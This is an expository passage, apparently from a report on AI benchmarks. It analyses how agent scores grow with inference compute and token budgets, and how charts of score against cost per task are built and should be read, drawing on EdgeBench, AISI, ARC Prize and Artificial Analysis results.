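*EdgeBench* also fits a formula to progress over time. Five models made three 12-hour runs on each of the 134 tasks, which range from software and optimisation to formal proofs and games. The best score so far, averaged over all tasks, followed what the researchers call a log-sigmoid law:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Khatri and colleagues fitted the same curve to reinforcement learning, but used compute instead of t, the time spent on the task, and added a starting score. S_max is again the ceiling, t_mid is the midpoint and β is the steepness. With a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 0.97, the curve comes within 0.3 points of all six scores that *EdgeBench* lists for Opus 4.8.

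| Hours | Measured score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | – | 53.0 |

The proposed explanation treats a task as a network of parts, each worth some points. Finished parts help the agent complete their neighbours, as a working data pipeline makes it possible to test a model. Let x be the share of the attainable score the agent has reached. If the parts are well mixed, the number of links between finished and unfinished parts is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is therefore slow at first, when there is little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little remains:

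dx / d(ln t) = β · x · (1 − x)

The solution is x/(1 − x) = (t/t_mid)^β, which rearranges to the formula above. The logarithm of time comes from the further assumption that each additional level of difficulty multiplies how much an agent has to search.

The fit is very close, with an average R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but this is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because averages of best-so-far scores over many tasks are smooth and can only rise, so many S-curves fit them well. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 for a curve based on a normal distribution of log times and 0.717 for a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The data therefore support an S-shape but don't determine its exact form. The same shape could arise without any network, because tasks take different lengths of time. Individual runs often had long plateaus and sudden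 jumps.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within 1 point. The result is useful, but the test was easy because Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12. The curve is also a function of hours instead of tokens, so a faster model gets more inference compute in the same time.

### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model may solve tasks that older ones could not, succeed more often on the same tasks, or use fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these improvements reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model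 to the newest on tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens per success, newest relative to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | 0.25 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 0.67 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 0.81 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | 0.68 (not significant) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | 1.07 (not significant) |
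| HealthBench | +10 | +1 (not significant) | 0.51 |

AISI concludes that progress came mainly from newer models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models also used far fewer tokens on some benchmarks. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. However, AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

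These improvements differ in how they affect the amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training compute. An older model can compensate for lower efficiency with a larger token budget, but a larger budget doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves.

Newer models also tended to gain more from each increase in the budget. On both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of the six models, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The pattern was much clearer on the capture-the-flag tasks, but almost absent on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

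*EdgeBench* reports a similar trend. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, the gain over the first two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In a fit to the leading models, the gain doubled about every three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but more of their submissions were improvements.

These results suggest that training and inference compute reinforce each other, as the cross term in Apple's formula also implies. But the studies use release date as a stand-in for training compute, which is undisclosed. Newer models may also have better training data, more training on long tasks, or more of the ability that Tillman calls compute extrapolation, so the studies can't show how much of the steeper slope is due to training compute alone.

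### Task length and tokens

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared the two for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task. The relationship was a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that is ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if the exponent b is 1, and five times as many if b is 0.7. AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponents imply. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and b is 1, an hour-long task takes 300,000 and a 40-hour task takes 12 million.

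The power law helps explain why benchmark curves are smooth even though each task has a fairly definite minimum budget. If the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of the time they take humans, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, as with questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects time horizons, a common measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon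 rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

The larger budget also makes progress look faster. A low token limit has little effect on older models' results, because they fail most long tasks at any budget, but it prevents newer models from completing many tasks they could have finished. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months, based on a longer period and the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or growing 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

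With 20 times the tokens, the measured horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, although the power law alone would suggest that an agent had enough tokens for tasks at least 20 times as long. The power law describes the fewest tokens needed for a success on each task, while the horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, and some runs fail no matter how many tokens remain.

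### Comparing agents with people

Ord asks whether ten times the tokens helps an AI as much as ten times the time helps a person. METR compares agents and people by plotting their scores against cost. It expects the curve for agents to be flatter on most current tasks, with agents doing better at low spending and people at high spending. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

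Suppose that with a budget of x dollars, an agent scores 30 + 10·log₁₀(x) and a person scores 20·log₁₀(x). The curves cross at $1,000, where both score 60. If the agent gained 12 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 10, they would cross at about $5,600. The crossing point is a measure that uses the whole curve, but a small change in slope can move it a long way. METR considers a single score at a reasonable budget sufficient if the agent's curve levels off early. If scores keep rising, a single score can mislead, as the AI researcher Noam Brown has also argued.

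By Ord's figures, the number of tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, while the length of the tasks models could do grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. Ord warns that the task-length trend leaves out this growth in token use. Redwood Research replies that longer tasks naturally use more compute, and suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on better returns to inference.

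AISI's results partly support each side. The successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed no more per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones, as Redwood's argument requires. But at 80% reliability, extending the time horizon sevenfold took 20 times as many tokens, or almost three times as many per hour of human work.

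## Charts of score against cost per task

Two models can get the same benchmark score with very different amounts of inference compute. In September 2024 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's o1-preview on its first set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 21.2% of the public puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 solved 21%, but o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) argues that no single score is objective once a system can vary its inference compute, and predicts many more charts of accuracy against compute. Outsiders can rarely measure compute, so many of these charts show dollars per task instead.

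### From tokens to dollars

Each point on such a chart represents one model at one setting, such as GPT-6 Astra at high effort. The vertical axis shows the score and the horizontal axis shows the average cost of a task. Developers usually charge one price for new input, a much lower one for cached input (text the server has already processed and stored) and a higher one for output. If T is the number of tokens of each kind and p is the price per token, a task costs

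cost = p_new · T_new + p_cached · T_cached + p_out · T_out

The evaluator averages this cost over all tasks. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, since its index combines several tests.

The order of two models can reverse when the horizontal axis changes from tokens to dollars. In the table, model A has the list prices of GPT-6 Astra, and model B has those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a less expensive OpenAI model. The token counts are invented, and both models have the same score.

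| Per task | A: tokens | A: price per million | A: cost | B: tokens | B: price per million | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 50,000 | $10 | $0.50 | 125,000 | $2 | $0.25 |
| Cached input | 600,000 | $1 | $0.60 | 1,500,000 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Output | 20,000 | $50 | $1.00 | 50,000 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Total | 670,000 | | $2.10 | 1,675,000 | | $0.90 |

Model A uses 60% fewer tokens than Model B, but Model B costs 57% less, so which one looks better depends on whether the chart plots score against tokens or against dollars.

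Real models can also rank differently by cost than by output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol uses 10% to 30% more output tokens than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but costs 31% less per task at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI changed only the price of cached input, which it halved. Artificial Analysis calls the effect on the overall price slight, so the newer model probably also read less input.

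Cost per task depends on the mix of token types as well as the number of tokens. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each type of token cost 2.5 times as much. With the same mix, Astra would have cost 17% less than Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it cost about 15% more, so a larger share of its tokens must have been output or uncached input.

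### Reading the efficient frontier

A point is on the efficient frontier, or Pareto frontier, if no other system has a higher score or a lower cost without being worse on the other measure. A buyer who cares only about score and cost can ignore every point off the frontier.

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, consists of simple games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 with two versions of the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long sessions. Costs are for the whole test.

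| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Only two of the eight runs are on the frontier. The run at max effort with the adapter cost the least, and only the run at high effort with the adapter scored higher, by 1.3 points for another $1,485. The 1.3-point difference could easily be noise, in which case max effort with the adapter is the best choice.

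In the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to max added 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. The model did more reasoning before each action but needed fewer actions, so it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens in total. An effort setting therefore does not reliably indicate how much inference compute an agent uses.

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. At max effort, switching to the adapter raised the score by 36 points and lowered the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Each point on the chart therefore reflects both the model and its software.

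*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the adapter. ARC Prize also runs contests in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. In December 2026, the winning scores were 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%.

The contest systems use far less inference compute. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would have cost $18, about a thousandth of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's least expensive run. The comparison is rough because the games may differ, and because the $18 covers hardware rental while the GPT-6 Astra figure is a developer's list price.

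Some of that saving came from extra training. Frieder started with an open model of 176 billion parameters, removed some of its experts, stored most of the rest at three bits per number, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. One entry in each contest also used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. The $18 does not include the cost of any of this training.

### One result at three prices

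ARC Prize's best-known chart shows a December 2024 preview of OpenAI's o3. The foundation tested the model on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at two levels of inference compute. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% and used 33.5 million tokens in total. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens. The score rose 11.8 points for about 172 times the compute, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase.

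OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first estimate for the 400 public puzzles: $6,677 for 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. According to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it switched again in December 2025 to o3-pro's price of $80 per million. The costs per puzzle below are calculated from these prices and the token counts.

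| Estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples (75.7%) | 1,024 samples (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The points moved by a factor of ten along the cost axis, although the model, its answers and the compute it used did not change. Sherwood News reported that the March revision raised the cost from about $3,400 to as much as $30,000 per puzzle. One row of the foundation's table still seems to use the March price. It lists $66,772 for the public puzzles with 6 samples, but 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost $8,880.

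The revisions change how both compute levels compare with anything else on the chart, such as ARC Prize's estimate that a person solves a puzzle for about $5, but not the ratio between the two levels, since both use the same price per token. ARC Prize also left the 1,024-sample result off its leaderboard chart, which excluded systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

The original chart placed o3 well above o1, but Forethought points out that nobody had tested the two at the same cost. The cheaper o3 configuration used more than ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The chart therefore couldn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model.

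OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. The Decoder reports that it scored only 41% at low effort. In the same round of tests, o4-mini scored 21% for about 5 cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a similar score.

### What the dollar axis mixes together

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most or all of the difference comes from Sol's lower token prices. Its output and uncached input tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, and its cached input tokens cost a tenth as much. With the same token usage, Sol would have cost 10% to 20% as much as Astra, depending on the share of cached input.

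OpenAI sells Sol's tokens for less, possibly because Sol is a smaller model that needs fewer FLOP per token, runs on more efficient hardware, or is sold at a lower margin. The price list doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

Batching, or serving many users on the same chips at once, can also greatly lower the cost. A chip that generates text for one user spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and the same loaded weights can serve many users. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour. If it serves one user at 100 tokens per second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour at $8.33 per million. If it serves 50 users at 60 tokens per second each, it uses the same compute per token but produces 10.8 million tokens an hour at $0.28 per million.

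A company can also move its own points to the left by lowering its prices. OpenAI priced new input and output tokens 20% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and cached input tokens 60% lower. A task that used the same number of each kind of token would therefore cost at least 20% less with the new model, even if it took just as much compute.

The cost frontier and the output-token frontier can include different companies. In November 2026, OpenAI held most of both. Anthropic and Meta also had models on the cost frontier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model on the output-token frontier. Meta's place on the cost frontier seems to depend on low prices. Its Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 at max effort, for a third of the cost per task.

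Costs are comparable only within one version of a benchmark. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra at max effort a score of 61 at $1.67 per task on an older version of its index, and 53 at $3.26 on the version it used for the model's launch. A September update had removed GPQA Diamond, on which models had little room left to improve, and added long projects with thousands of source files, which use more tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same model therefore moved down and to the right on the chart.

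Training compute doesn't appear on either axis. Suppose a new model matches an older one's score at half the cost per task. Its developer may have trained a smaller model on much more data, using more training compute to reduce inference compute, as Sardana and colleagues describe. It may also have found a better training method that uses no extra compute, or halved its price. All three would put the model at the same point on the chart, so these charts can't show how much extra training compute is needed to save a given amount of inference compute. Prices may also include part of the cost of training, since companies have to recover that cost from customers.

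### Why a given score gets cheaper while the top score gets dearer

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). At that rate, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original cost remains after a year, a 13-fold fall. Roodman measured the decline for Epoch AI on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Roodman found the least expensive system that could reach it at each date, then tracked how that lowest cost changed over time.

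The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate that varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The fall also slows after a system first reaches the score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it.

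In one example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That estimate used the price per token, which leaves out changes in the number of tokens a model needs. The newer estimate includes them because it uses the cost per question. Both estimates use prices, so they also reflect discounts and losses. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on the essay by Roodman and Bye, asked how much more slowly prices would fall if investors didn't fund AI companies' losses.

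Buyers' bills may not fall at this rate. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52%. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than prices per token fell. The 52% estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those that models may have seen in training changed the annual rate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, on which the main estimate is 0.73.

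Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found in the same data that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold. Both can happen because the leading models keep reaching higher scores, which need more compute.

Suppose, for example, that every 20 extra points multiply the cost per task by 100, and that the cost of reaching any given score falls 13-fold a year. Suppose also that developers are willing to spend enough to raise the top score from 50% to 70% and then to 90%.

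| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **$1** | $0.08 | $0.006 |
| 70% | $100 | **$7.70** | $0.59 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $770 | **$59** |

Along each row, the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year. The cost of the top score, in bold, rises 7.7-fold a year because reaching the higher score multiplies the cost by 100, which outweighs the 13-fold fall. If developers raised the top score by only 10 points a year, its cost would fall slightly, because the higher score would multiply the cost by only 10.

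### Publishing whole curves

If a chart shows only one point per model, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better curve of score against cost or from a larger budget on the same curve. Forethought recommended in 2025 that developers plot new and old models over overlapping ranges of cost, alongside repeated sampling and human performance. In June 2026, Noam Brown argued for publishing curves instead of single scores.

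Another reason to publish costs is that agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost, and the more expensive one isn't always better. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes two agents tested on web tasks by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs agents under common conditions. One scored 40% for $1,577 and the other 42% for $171.

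The main practical objection is the cost of testing. HAL spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once, or about $490 for each pairing of model and benchmark. Running each test eight times to show how much the results vary would cost about $320,000. Testing each model at five settings as well would bring the total to about $1.6 million, if every setting cost the same. A single PaperBench evaluation, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The eight GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $226,000 in total.

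The extra cost of measuring a curve instead of a single point depends on how the evaluator varies the budget. If each budget is twice the previous one, all the smaller budgets together cost less than the largest, so the whole curve costs less than twice as much as its top point. When the budget is a token limit, evaluators can read the results for smaller budgets from the record of one long run, as AISI did. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. Each effort setting needs a separate run because the model behaves differently at each one.

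Testing fewer tasks also saves money. On benchmarks with simple questions and answers, researchers have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping just the tasks that past systems solved 30% to 70% of the time. This selection could distort a curve, because a task of medium difficulty at one budget may be easy at ten times that budget and impossible at a tenth.
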